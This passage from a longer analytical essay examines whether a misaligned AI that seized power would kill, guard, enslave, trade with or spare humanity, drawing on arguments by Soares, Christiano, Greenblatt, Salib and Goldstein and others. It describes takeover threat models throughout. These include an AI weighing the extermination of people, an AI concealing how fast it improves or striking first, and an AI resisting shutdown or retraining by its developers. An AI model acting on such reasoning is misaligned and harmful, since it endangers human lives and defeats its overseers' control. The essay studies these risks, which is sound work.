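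Greenblatt also points out that measures that fail to prevent an eventual takeover could still reduce these deaths. For example, better pandemic protection might save hundreds of millions of people from an early, clumsy takeover attempt, even if a more capable AI took control ten years later.

### Kill, guard or leave free

Soares argues that an AI that has already won would still have a reason to kill people, because people who have just built one superintelligence might build another. People alone would be no match for the first, but the second could be a problem for it. In a footnote to *But why would the AI kill us?* he considers whether the AI could watch everyone instead. The monitoring would have to catch any attempt to build a rival, even while people did their best to evade it, and he thinks taking people apart for materials sounds much easier.

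The AI could kill people, guard them, or leave them free. Killing is its best option only if it would lose less that way than by doing either of the others. The table below gives each loss as a share of everything the AI would have if it won and nobody ever troubled it again. The figures are invented to show how the comparison changes as the AI gets stronger.

| Stage | Leave people free | Guard them | Kill them |
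|---|---|---|---|
| The AI depends on human workers | 20% | 15% | 40% |
| It has its own workforce but few machines to spare | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| It controls all industry | 1% | About a billionth or less | About a billionth or less |

In the first two rows, people left free have a one in five chance of defeating the AI, either directly or by building a rival. If the AI guards them, it uses a tenth of its machines and still has a 5% chance of being defeated, for a combined expected loss of about 15%. In the first row, killing them has a 40% chance of ruining the AI, because the power might fail or the survivors might destroy the servers. That chance falls to 5% once the AI can manage without human workers.

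Killing is clearly the best option only in the second row, where it beats guarding by ten percentage points. In that case, the AI would spare people only if their survival made up more than about a tenth of everything it cared about. Greenblatt thinks killing could also help an AI just after a takeover. If the AI has won without gaining total dominance, exterminating most people might slightly or greatly improve its odds of staying in power.

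By the third row, both options require almost nothing of the AI. Christiano estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one in a billion chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written about the long-term effects of AI, responded to the footnote about monitoring. He wrote under the same post that several superintelligent AI police per person would use little energy compared with what people need to stay alive. The police could also run the places where people lived, so some of that energy would go to things people needed anyway.

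Whether an AI could guard everyone depends heavily on how much industry it has. The most powerful AI chips today draw around 1,000 watts each. If an AI needed one chip to guard each person, guarding eight billion people would take 8 trillion watts, more than twice the current average output of all the world's power stations. An AI limited to those power stations couldn't do it, but one that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would use only about one part in 48 trillion of its energy. Shulman's figure is lower because he assumes much better machines.

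The guards would also have to succeed for as long as people survived. Someone who argued with Shulman about this doubted that guards could hold people for 10³⁶ years, long enough for some genius to work out in his head how to build an AI and find somewhere to run it unseen. He conceded that a weaker AI probably wouldn't threaten the ruling one's existence, but said that killing everyone would still make sense if the possible damage outweighed the trouble of killing them. That is right for an indifferent AI. But over a few centuries, the guards' job looks much easier than Soares suggests. They wouldn't need to know what everyone was thinking, because the ruling AI could prevent much of the danger by keeping advanced computers out of human hands. Training a leading AI today takes a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city, and the ruling AI would own all the chip factories. Controlling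 computers would work less well if people learned to build a dangerous AI with very little hardware.

Another commenter doubted that people would be the ones to build a dangerous rival. A superintelligence would be far better than people at designing AIs, so it might face more danger from its own successors, or from copies of itself whose goals had changed. Killing every human would not remove that danger. The AI would need some way to police other AIs anyway, and it could presumably use the same system on people, who are much slower and easier to watch.

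Soares could still be right that killing people takes slightly fewer resources than guarding them. If so, a truly indifferent AI would kill everyone, because it would have no reason to give up even the smallest saving. But an AI in full control would save at most a billionth of its resources by killing people, so it would guard them if it valued their lives more than that. The disagreement between Soares and his critics is then again about whether the AI would care at all. In the middle stage, an AI could value people's lives a thousand times more than that and still decide to kill them.

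### Wars between AIs

The third row assumes that the AI has no equal. If several powerful AIs share the world after humanity's defeat, each may be completely safe from people but still have much to fear from the others. Christiano considers war between AIs the most likely cause of humanity's death after a takeover. In his comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he treats it as basically the same problem as the weak AI that kills to win. In both cases, something that matters very little to AIs as a whole, such as a few days' growth or the resources people live on, becomes extremely important to one AI in a conflict with an equal.

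Suppose two AIs each have an even chance of winning a war, and one could raise its chance to 51% by destroying power stations that the other shares with a hundred million people. The attack would raise its expected winnings by 1% of everything at stake. In peacetime, it would give up about a billionth of that total by sparing people, so the war makes killing them worth ten million times as much to it. People would be in more danger if they worked for one of the AIs or lived near its factories, because harming them would then weaken that AI.

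The likelihood of such a war depends on how many AIs hold power and how well they get along. Some commenters on Soares's post think several competing AIs are more likely than the single early winner he expects, but they disagree about whether AIs would cooperate more easily than people do. One compares the AIs to the European colonial powers, which constantly fought each other but still conquered much of the world. He expects the AIs to eventually settle their differences by agreement.

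A settlement between AIs would remove the military reason to kill people, but people would have to survive the fighting first. AIs that could predict who would win would have good reason to settle without fighting, since a war would destroy things both of them wanted. So Christiano's route depends on AIs that are roughly equal, badly informed about each other's strength or unable to trust each other's promises. Human wars have often started in these conditions, but it is hard to say whether superintelligent AIs would be better at avoiding war.

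### How hard it would be to kill everyone

An AI might have good reasons to kill people and still be unable to kill all of them. In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Its lead author, Michael Vermeer, described the study in a Scientific American article, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

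The team examined nuclear war, engineered disease and climate change. They concluded that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. They considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat, but a very difficult one to carry out, because some communities would isolate themselves. Ordinary carbon emissions wouldn't kill everyone, since people could move towards the poles, but the team judged that enough of certain much more potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable.

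According to Vermeer, an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: the aim of causing it, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to get human help and stay hidden for long enough, and the ability to keep operating after society had collapsed. He thinks someone could plausibly build such an AI, perhaps without meaning to, but says that each extinction scenario would be immensely hard to carry out and that none could happen by accident.

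That last claim is true only of the scenarios in the study. An AI-run industry that kept doubling would eventually overheat the Earth with its waste heat, even if the AI didn't want anyone dead. The study is better evidence about an AI still fighting for power with roughly today's tools.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that studies and publicises threats to human survival, objected to the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argues that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01% of the country's nine million people. That figure leaves out everyone else who died in the five days of fighting, but including them would still give well under 0.1%. The Observatory argues that once an AI is in control, it can cause extinction by any method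 and over any length of time.

A commenter on that reply complained that it changed the question, because RAND had deliberately limited itself to ways of killing everyone. That is a fair defence of the study, but the Observatory is right that an AI that conquers humanity before killing everyone doesn't need a weapon that can reach every village during the war. The Dutch example also shows that surrender doesn't make people safe. During the occupation, the Germans and their collaborators sent more than 100,000 Jews from the Netherlands to their deaths, around ninety times as many people as had died in the Rotterdam bombing. The occupiers wanted those people dead, and by then very little could stop them, even though killing them wasn't necessary to hold the country.

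RAND's standard of extinction is much too strict for people who want to know whether they will live. Vermeer notes that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and that a few thousand could be enough to revive the species. The study wouldn't count this as extinction, though about eight billion people would be dead. Even a war that killed the same share of the world's population as the Second World War did would now kill around 300 million people. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* reports that the full study examined three ways AI could cause nuclear war and rates two of them as serious risks, though it finds that nuclear war probably wouldn't kill everyone.

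An AI that killed people to gain power would have little reason to kill everyone. Armies, governments and engineers can resist it or build a rival, but a few thousand herders in a remote valley can't do either, and finding all of them would take a lot of work. To guard against their descendants building an AI centuries later, it could monitor the valley. So an AI that killed for power could easily kill billions of people and still leave some alive.

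Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, guesses that an AI takeover would itself kill around 25% of people on average, assuming that industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction. That average includes a 5% chance that the takeover kills everyone. He calls the topic very speculative, and his numbers are rough guesses. On these numbers, extinction accounts for five of the 25 percentage points, and takeovers that some people survive account for the other 20, or about 1.6 billion deaths on average.

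## Whether an AI would gain by enslaving people or trading with them

People who can do useful work may be worth more to an AI alive than dead. An AI in control of the world could force people to work, as in stories about robot slave-masters, or it could pay them. Either way, it would keep people for their work only as long as it had nothing better to use.

### When forced labour pays

Some farming societies have forced people to work and others have hired them. To explain the difference, the economist Evsey Domar asked in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969) when a landowner gains by owning the workers as well as the land. He published the argument as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970).

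Suppose good land is free to anyone who will farm it. A labourer can keep everything he grows on his own farm, so nobody can hire him for less than that, and an employer who pays that much has nothing left. Landowners who don't farm can live off their estates only if somebody stops the workers from leaving. Domar concludes that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but not all three. His main case is Russia, where the government gave estates to its soldiers while peasants were moving away to newly conquered land in the east and southeast. Russian peasants were free before 1550 but had become serfs a century later.

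When workers are plentiful and land is scarce, wages fall until they barely cover food. A free labourer then costs little more than a slave and gives less trouble, so an employer gains nothing by owning him. Domar also gives the owner's calculation for less extreme cases. If a free worker produces 100 and earns 70, while a slave produces only 80 but costs 30 to keep, the owner makes 30 from the free worker and 50 from the slave. If wages fell to 40, he would make 60 from the free worker, so hiring would be more profitable.

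Domar made this hypothesis for human societies, and he thought scarce labour would lead to serfdom only if the government was also willing to stop workers from leaving. Labour became scarce in England after the Black Death, yet serfdom did not come back. Domar suggests that the landowners who had lost the most peasants wanted workers to be free to move, so landowners couldn't unite behind a ban on moving. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie tested the economic part of the hypothesis on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages in 1757. They found that more land per worker increased coercion overall, though they describe the wider historical evidence as mixed.

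An AI that had defeated humanity would hold the powers of a government, so it wouldn't have to persuade anyone else to stop workers from leaving. But unlike a Russian landowner, it could also build a machine to do the work.

### Few robots, then many

While the AI had few robots and still depended on human workers, using a robot to do a technician's job would take it away from other work. If that lost the AI $500 a day, and a technician cost $30 a day to feed and house and $20 a day to guard, forcing the technician to work would save the AI $450 a day.

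Forced labour of this kind has also been used outside farming. In 1944, when much of its own workforce was in the army, Germany had more than seven million foreign workers and prisoners of war working in its factories, mines and fields, most of them against their will. An AI could probably guard workers with fewer resources than Germany used, since running one chip to guard each of 50 million workers would take less than 2% of the world's electricity.

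Still, a resentful technician can ruin a batch of chips in ways that are hard to trace. The AI might also be able to pay people very well at almost no expense, for example with a formula for a new medicine, so force would save it very little. If several AIs needed the same workers, they might bid against each other and want people to be free to change employers, like the English landowners who had lost their peasants. Both paid work and enslavement are plausible in this period, enslavement more so if one AI controls everything and needs a lot of work done quickly.

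Later, robots may be plentiful enough to do the technician's job for $1 a day. Even if he needs no guard and keeping him alive costs only $5 a day, the AI would lose $4 a day by using him instead of a robot.

The gap could become much wider than that. Crops turn less than 1% of the sunlight they receive into food, while solar panels turn about 20% into electricity, so the land that grows one person's 100 watts of food could supply at least 2,000 watts of electricity. A labourer can sustain about 75 watts of physical work during a shift, and an electric motor can do the same work on around 100 watts. The land could instead run two of today's leading AI chips day and night, and later chips would presumably do much more with the same power.

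In Domar's crowded countries, wages stop falling at subsistence because people can't live on less, and former slaves become poor tenants. Competition from machines could push the value of human work below subsistence. An AI would then have no reason to own or hire workers. It would keep slaves permanently only if it wanted people to serve it for some reason other than what they produced. If slavery ended this way, most people would no longer be needed, which could put them in more danger than slavery did.

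### Comparative advantage and the price of food

Economists have a well-known reply to the fear that people will become useless. Law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein give a simple version of it in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), using the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour. She could prepare her tax return in half an hour, twice as fast as Betty, an accountant who charges $300 for it. But Alice would lose $500 in legal fees by doing it herself, so she hires Betty. Betty has a comparative advantage in tax returns, which means that she gives up less than Alice does by preparing one.

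Both sides can also gain from trade when one is an AI that is better at everything. Suppose the AI's robot can assemble 100 circuit boards or sort 50 kilos of scrap metal in an hour, while a person can assemble one board or sort five kilos. For each kilo sorted, the robot makes two fewer boards, while the person makes only a fifth of a board less. If they trade one board per kilo, the person gets five boards for an hour's sorting instead of the one he could have made. The AI gives up five boards for those five kilos, instead of the ten it would forgo if its robot sorted them.

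But the person also needs food. In an eight-hour day he sorts 40 kilos, which the robot could do in 48 minutes. The robot could make 80 boards in that time, so the AI will never give him more than 80 boards for the day's work. If the land and energy that feed him for a day could instead run the robot for two hours, he would need to trade 200 boards for his food. He would therefore starve, even though he is better off trading than not trading.

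Salib and Goldstein accept that this could happen, but say it depends on which resource the AI is shortest of. If it is short of energy, people compete with its servers for power, and it has a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve. If it is short of computer chips, it can pay people in food and energy to do jobs that would otherwise use chips, since people don't need chips to live. Salib and Goldstein think trade with an AI that is short of chips could go on for a very long time, however clever the AI became.

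Chips seem unlikely to remain an AI's main shortage once it controls the world's industry, because it could use its energy and raw materials to build more chip factories. A lasting shortage of chips is most likely early on, when robots are scarce too.

Comparative advantage also implies only that trading is better than not trading, and a strong enough AI could instead take what it wants. People own land, mines and power stations that it might want to buy, but Salib and Goldstein point out that such purchases keep the peace only until the property has changed hands. The AI wouldn't need to buy property it could seize at little risk, or pay wages for work it could get by threats.

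### Ants, horses, cows and bees

People who doubt that AIs would trade with us often say that we don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks we would happily trade with ants if we could tell them what we want. She estimates that a million ants would work for about $5 worth of food a day and could keep the floor of a small cafeteria clean. Ants could also clear pipes, mend cracks and chase off other insects. Even a simple message like "leave the house and we'll put honey in the garden" would benefit both sides.

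We don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them, but AIs can talk to people. Grace concedes that this may not be enough for AIs to trade with us. Ants can do many things that we can't, whereas AIs may eventually be able to do everything that people can. People would then be less useful to AIs than talking ants would be to us. She thinks people may remain useful for a number of niche tasks for a while.

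Communication also makes slavery possible. Grace notes that we can't force ants to work for us, because all we can do is kill them and take their crumbs. People understand threats, so an AI that can offer a technician a wage can also threaten to harm his children if he refuses to work.

Soares wrote *But why would the AI kill us?* partly in response to Grace. He compares people to cows, which we keep because we can't yet turn their parts into anything more useful than a cow. He expects the number of cows to fall sharply if laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply. He thinks an AI would likewise stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner, or into a drone it wouldn't have to pay. The same argument applies equally to the land and energy that support people.

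Horses show how quickly this can happen. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about three million in 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as ever, and no doubt they had a comparative advantage over tractors at something, but their work was no longer worth their feed and stabling. Nobody had to hate horses for their numbers to fall. However, most of the decline came from breeding fewer of them, which is a gentler process than Soares has in mind for people.

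Some optimists prefer examples from biology, where very unequal species often live together to the benefit of both. Gelada monkeys let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves find rodents more easily near the herd. Humans could wipe out honeybees but protect them because they pollinate crops. These optimists argue that greater intelligence would help an AI cooperate with us or avoid us as much as it would help it destroy us, so they see no reason to expect destruction to become more common than it is in nature.

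The argument leaves out that a more capable species gets better at replacing its partners as well as cooperating with them. In the bee example, California's almond growers rent around two million hives each spring, at roughly $200 each, but they would rent far fewer if a machine could do a hive's work for $20. We leave most jellyfish alone because we have little use for the open ocean, while many rainforest species have died out because we wanted their land.

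A weaker species can also suffer from being useful to a stronger one. More than 20 billion chickens are alive today because people eat them and their eggs. An AI that found a lasting use for people might keep large numbers of them in poor conditions.

### Bargaining before a decisive defeat

An AI that hasn't yet won has another reason to bargain with people, because it would suffer losses in fighting them. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, since war destroys things that both sides want and could divide without fighting.

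His reasoning applies to a conflict between people and an AI. Suppose the AI would win a war with probability 0.8, the winner would take a prize worth 100, and each side would lose 10 by fighting. If they fight, the AI can expect 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70, and people can expect 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. The AI therefore prefers any deal that gives it more than 70, and people prefer any deal that leaves them more than 10, so both sides would be better off with any split that gives the AI between 70 and 90.

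Fearon gives three reasons why states might fight anyway. They may have private information about their strength and a motive to bluff, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide.

Even if none of these gets in the way, people might not get much. The most they can hold out for is:

their chance of winning × the prize + what war would cost the AI

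In the example, this is 20 + 10 = 30. If the AI is 99% sure to win and would lose only 0.1 by fighting, people can get at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. If it is certain to win and would lose one billionth of the prize by fighting, people can get at most one billionth of the prize.

One per cent could still be enough for people to live on if the AI is patient and has no rivals, since keeping the Earth liveable would take even less from it than that. An AI that is impatient or racing a rival would mostly be gaining the Earth itself, and one per cent of the Earth would not feed eight billion people, who now farm about a third of its land.

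Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" system that would make war less attractive to an AI by automatically destroying things it wanted if it took over. This could improve people's bargaining position early on, but it would do much less against an AI with factories in space. The destruction could also endanger people living nearby.

Deals are harder to keep when the AI's power is growing fast. Suppose people and the AI are evenly matched this year and agree to split a prize worth 100 equally, but next year the AI will be 99% sure to win a war and would lose 0.1 in the fighting. It could then break the agreement and demand 98.9. If people fight now and lose 10 in the fighting, they can expect 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. If they wait, they can count on about 1, plus whatever they enjoy in the meantime. They may therefore attack now, even though both sides would prefer an equal split that lasted.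 Because the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to hide how fast it is improving, or to strike first. Robert Powell, another political scientist, analysed wars of this kind in 2006 as a commitment problem.

### The case for a lawful peace

Matthew Barnett, of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks misaligned AIs are more likely to settle with people than kill them, though he doesn't rule out killing. He sees no good reason to expect Fearon's causes of war to apply between people and AIs. He argues that AIs much better than people at most work could become vastly richer by selling their labour, so they wouldn't need to risk a takeover. He also thinks people would be too weak to be worth attacking. He compares such an attack to a billionaire robbing a minimum-wage worker because the worker is a threat to his power.

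People in this future would live on investments and pensions, because their labour would be worth little. Barnett thinks AIs would respect that property because they would want secure property themselves. Societies don't confiscate the savings of everyone over 80, partly because younger people would wonder whether they were next. AIs would have a similar worry, since newer AIs will eventually make them obsolete.

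This is the strongest part of his case, but AIs could protect each other's property without protecting ours. Settlers in the United States had firm property law among themselves while they took land from Native Americans. The Cherokee had treaties and a written constitution, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia had no authority over their territory. Six years later soldiers forced them off the land anyway, and thousands died. Taking Cherokee land didn't make the settlers' own titles less secure, because everyone could see who belonged to which group. An ageing AI might fear a precedent against obsolete AIs, but it needn't fear one that applied only to humans.

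Barnett's argument is stronger when many AIs hold power and none could safely break the law alone. It is much weaker if the AIs can agree to leave people out, or if one no longer has to worry about the others.

Salib and Goldstein worry more than Barnett about what happens under present law. A company owns its AI and may shut it down or retrain it, and it has good reason to if the AI is misaligned. The AI, expecting this, has good reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked. In their illustration, peace is worth 3,000 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1,000. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the other side gets nothing.

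The law can't fix this by threatening the AI with punishment, because the AI already expects to be shut down. A contract not to fight wouldn't help either, because if one side destroyed the other, no court would be left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, much as corporations can. An AI could then earn computing time by designing a vaccine, for example, and a court could enforce each of these small bargains. In their model, a single trade is worth only 3 to each side, but after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

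There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who were given Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But in both cases the groups had similar abilities, and neither could expect to stop needing the other's work within a few years.

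That difference matters a lot in the model. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. However, if each side values each trade even 0.06% less than the one before, the total value of the trades can never exceed 5,000. A 0.06% chance each time that trade will end for good has the same effect. If the two sides trade daily, they must expect trade to last more than about four and a half years on average for it to be worth more than attacking. The figures are invented, but an AI that expected robots to replace human workers within two years might well not expect trade to last long enough. Attacking also remains the best response to an opponent who is about to attack, so trade keeps the peace only if each side trusts the other not to strike first.

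Salib and Goldstein propose rights for AIs roughly as capable as people. They don't claim that rights would restrain an AI that could easily overpower humanity, and they say the proposal would fail if human work lost its value. They would also deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private, because a sudden or hidden gain in power would upset the balance between AIs and people. These restrictions are sensible, but they would have to hold for as long as people wanted the bargain to last, and competition between companies and countries creates strong pressure to loosen them.

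Deals could still help before anyone has won. For example, an AI that expects its developers to replace it might accept computing time now instead of attempting a takeover that might fail. But if the AI later became strong enough to ignore the courts, someone else would have to enforce its promises. Other AIs might do so if they gained from it. Otherwise, people would have to hope that the AI kept its word even when it would gain by breaking it. An AI that kept its promises in that situation would have at least one of the values its developers wanted.

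## Whether a misaligned AI might still care a little about people

A misaligned AI could still have picked up some of the values its developers wanted, such as keeping promises or caring whether people live. After a complete victory, it wouldn't have to care much to spare people, because a patient AI with no rivals would lose little by doing so. Disagreement about whether humanity would survive a defeat is therefore mostly about whether the AI would care at all.

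In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that AIs in control would be about 85% likely to have some small motivation to keep people alive. He gives perhaps a 30% chance that the motivation would be large, meaning more than a thousandth of what the AI wanted. Both figures include motives that other parties might give the AI, so his chance that the AI itself would care must be lower. A reader who replied to him put the chance of any such motive, from either source, at no more than 15%, and the chance that training would produce suitable care at about 1%.

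### The case for expecting a little kindness

Christiano made the fullest case that a misaligned AI might care slightly about people in his comments on Soares's *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023). Soares argues that wanting other minds to get what they want, even very alien ones, is itself a human value, and that other minds won't share it just because it is generous. An ant queen, for example, wouldn't wish us well just because we wished her well. Christiano doesn't dispute this, but he objects to the further idea that an AI would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms.

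Christiano uses "kindness" to mean respecting the preferences of whatever weaker beings exist, enough to make a trivial effort for them but not a big sacrifice. He thinks humans, the only intelligent species we can observe, would spend much more than a millionth of their resources on this. A millionth of the world's yearly income is about $100 million, and the World Wide Fund for Nature alone raises several times that. An AI would need far less kindness than that to spare people. Christiano finds it striking that anyone is confident AIs would have a million times less kindness than humans.

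Part of his reasoning is that training probably gives a mind many loosely related concerns. The more of them there are, the more chances there are for one to be kind. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent concerns of equal weight, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being kindness towards existing people. The chance that at least one of them is kind is:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

If an AI had a thousand equally weighted concerns and one of them was kindness toward people, that kindness would make up a thousandth of what the AI wanted. But if each concern had only a one-in-a-billion chance of being kindness, the chance that any of them was would be only about one in a million. So a messy mix of preferences helps people a lot only if kindness isn't extremely rare among the concerns that training produces.

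Christiano gives reasons to think such kindness isn't so rare. Developers train AIs to imitate humans, who are sometimes kind, and AIs usually do well in training by being kind to people. One commenter in *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?*, a compilation of this debate, expects an AI built from a language model to start out about as kind as humans, though later training could make it much more or less so. Another replies that a model can write kindly without preferring to be kind. *Niceness is unnatural* rejects the more ambitious hope that young minds growing up among others with their own desires will commonly come to value compassion for its own sake.

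### Whether human kindness was an accident

As Christiano summarises it, Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on many accidents of our history. Our ancestors needed to trade favours, couldn't keep exact track of who was related to whom, and understood other people by imagining being them. On this view, aliens that evolved differently might have a 5% chance of being nice, and AIs trained by present methods would have almost none.

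Christiano thinks a long list of causes is evidence against Yudkowsky's conclusion. If ten unrelated causes each made humans a little kinder, other minds will presumably have their own such causes, and the differences should partly average out. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if human kindness came from one very peculiar cause.

Christiano also considers the objection that we single out kindness as a trait AIs might share only because humans happen to have it. It would be silly to expect AIs to love art because we do. He replies that any species building a powerful AI has reason to wonder whether it will be kind, even if the species itself is not. That is a good answer, but humans are still only one example, and the evolution that produced us is very different from the process that trains AIs.

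Christiano finds one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings when our ancestors weren't clever enough to work out when kindness didn't benefit them. Developers keep training an AI as it becomes cleverer, so training could remove kindness that the AI no longer needs. Christiano replies that this would happen only if kindness were a disadvantage in training. An AI that answers customers' questions rarely gains by being cruel to them, though one that spent years in contests where showing mercy meant losing might well end up with no kindness. He accepts that arguments like these could lower the chance of slight kindness to 50% or somewhat less, but he doesn't think they can bring it close to zero.

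Care could also disappear after training, as AIs build new AIs and compete for resources. A commenter in the same compilation expects small amounts of care to wear away over many such generations. Others reply that caring very slightly about people would hardly slow an AI down. An AI that fell behind by one part in a million each time its industry doubled would be only 0.01% smaller after a hundred doublings. It would fall behind much faster if sparing people meant it had to stop growing. A patient AI could wait until the race was over to be kind, but people might not survive that long.

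### Whether care would survive reflection

An AI much smarter than people would probably examine its own aims, try to make them consistent and rewrite parts of itself. Even if an early AI had somehow come to want people to be free and get what they want, Yudkowsky and Soares mostly wouldn't expect that desire to survive these changes, they write on the companion site to If Anyone Builds It.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, explains in the compiled debate how an AI might stop caring about people without deciding to be cruel. Every word in "respecting the preferences of weak existing beings" is vague, and a superintelligence would presumably replace these ideas with better ones and then care about something else. Habryka compares this to the decline of belief in gods. Someone from an earlier age might be shocked that we do nothing for the spirits that make the crops grow,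 but we stopped because we no longer found spirits a useful idea, not because we became harsher towards them. He thinks an AI might come to care about some idealised version of a human, and he expects that after enough thought he may himself stop giving special consideration to beings who merely happen to be alive now.

Greenblatt finds this implausible as a prediction about humans. He thinks most people would, on reflection, want to preserve humans or aliens who didn't want to die. He also expects many to make binding commitments before they finish reflecting. A commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* adds that a mind with any kindness would steer its development away from results it found horrifying. The reply was that the AI might not be horrified. Many people have reasoned their way to the view that only pleasure and pain matter, agreeing with each step, even though the change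 dismayed their friends.

One weakness of the comparison with gods is that people stopped making offerings to crop spirits because they learned the spirits didn't exist, and an AI couldn't learn the same about people. It might learn that "what a person wants" is a much vaguer idea than it had thought, but it could still care about giving people what they want, just as doctors still care about health after learning how vague that idea is.

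### Slight care and slight sacrifices

Greenblatt measures how much an AI cares about people by the share of its resources it would give up for them. An AI could prefer that people live and still refuse to give up even a billionth of its resources to save them.

The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each person it kills, and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses for itself and 10 from each star it gives to people. This AI would accept a delay of only about half an hour to avoid killing everyone, although the reader expects it to slow its industry down enough for people to survive and to give them nothing beyond that. Killing all eight billion people would lose the AI 8 billion units. On Ord's estimates, a reachable galaxy has at least 50 billion stars on average, so a month's delay, which loses a quarter of a galaxy, would lose the AI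 more than 12 trillion units, over 1,500 times as much. In half an hour it might scan some brains, but it couldn't move eight billion people into shelters.

This AI has a fixed exchange rate between people and stars, so the more stars it would lose by sparing people, the less its care protects them. Human concerns often work differently. Someone who gives 1% of her income to charity often keeps giving 1% when her income doubles, and few people would agree to kill everyone on a planet in exchange for a galaxy, however much they wanted the galaxy. When Christiano writes of trillionths and Greenblatt of thousandths, they are describing concerns of this human kind. Training might produce either kind, and asking an AI whether it would rather people lived wouldn't reveal which kind it had, because the honest answer would be yes in both cases.

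Soares gives another reason why an AI that cares a little about people might still give them nothing. In his exchange with Christiano, he says that he might pay $5 for all the fish in the world to have their preferences satisfied. But he wouldn't if he could instead spend the $5 on satisfying their preferences in a way that ended with the fish learning the meaning of friendship. Likewise, an AI that could spend resources on people as they are might spend them on something similar that it liked better.

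### How care could go wrong

Yudkowsky and Soares call the right kind of care a narrow target. If Anyone Builds It distinguishes an AI that holds all human values, but gives them very little weight, from an AI that holds only some of them. The first would eventually set aside a small place where people could live well, but the second could produce a dreadful result even if it lacked only one value. For example, an AI that cared about everything good except novelty would make people relive the same best day forever. They don't expect this to happen, because engineers who could get so close would almost surely have been able to stop the AI and finish getting its values right.

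This is why Soares thinks slight care of the right kind is nearly as hard to achieve as full alignment. The hard part is getting the AI to care about the right thing, and increasing the amount of care would be comparatively easy. The sceptical reader of Greenblatt's notes concludes that developers who could manage the hard part wouldn't have lost control. But that assumes the right kind of care can arise only if developers know how to produce it. Christiano points out that humans evolved to be somewhat kind without anyone intending it. An AI could also care about people in the right way but much less than it cares about other things, just as many people who are fond of animals eat them every day.

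On their companion site, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose for the sake of argument that an AI sets aside a millionth or a billionth of the universe for "free people getting what they want". They list ways this could turn out badly. For example, the AI might grant any wish anyone made, within some small budget, and take no precautions. If one person in a million would wish for the end of humanity, 8,000 people alive today would do so, and only one of them would have to speak first. An AI that respected what people wanted overall would refuse that wish, because nearly everyone else wants to live, but the AI in this example cares about granting individual wishes.

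The AI might instead build people a small habitable world and satisfy all their apparent desires, including spiteful and vengeful ones. Or it might govern them forever by the values of the 2020s, when its training began in earnest. If a machine had fixed the values of the 1720s in place, the Atlantic slave trade would still be legal. Or the AI might decide that nearly all living things count equally as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber humans by more than 50 billion to one in the soil alone.

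Yudkowsky and Soares expect the truth to be stranger than these examples, which they don't offer as predictions. The unguarded wishes kill everyone almost at once, but people are still alive in the revenge-filled world, the permanent 2020s, and the future where an AI steers generations of people towards its own tastes. The examples are a strong argument that slight care could leave people with a bad future, but a much weaker one that it would leave them dead.

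Christiano replies in the compiled debate that most people who tried to help some creatures and found that the creatures hated it would try something else. An AI that could talk to people could ask them. Soares worries that, because people's preferences aren't very consistent, they might approve each step of a change and end up somewhere that would have appalled them at the start. Teenagers might permanently commit themselves to their current philosophy if they could. And an AI that wants to satisfy a baby's preferences has to decide whether to let the baby grow up.

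These difficulties are real for an AI that wants to give people a wonderful life, but they matter much less for one that only wants to avoid doing something people consider as bad as murder. Such an AI can refrain from killing people and leave them alone when it is unsure what else would help. Soares moved a little in this direction during the exchange. He said the argument might give at least a one in 1,000 chance that an AI with more or less random drives would keep existing humans and warp them to its taste instead of killing them, as he had expected.

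### What the AI might care about

An AI could care a little about people in several different ways, some of which would be compatible with letting them die. One commenter on *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* says they would spend a large part of their own resources to end factory farming but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens. An AI that felt this way about people would never torture them, but it might kill them painlessly.

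| What the AI wants | What it might do | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| The human species survives | Keep a few thousand people in a shelter | Most die and the rest live in containment |
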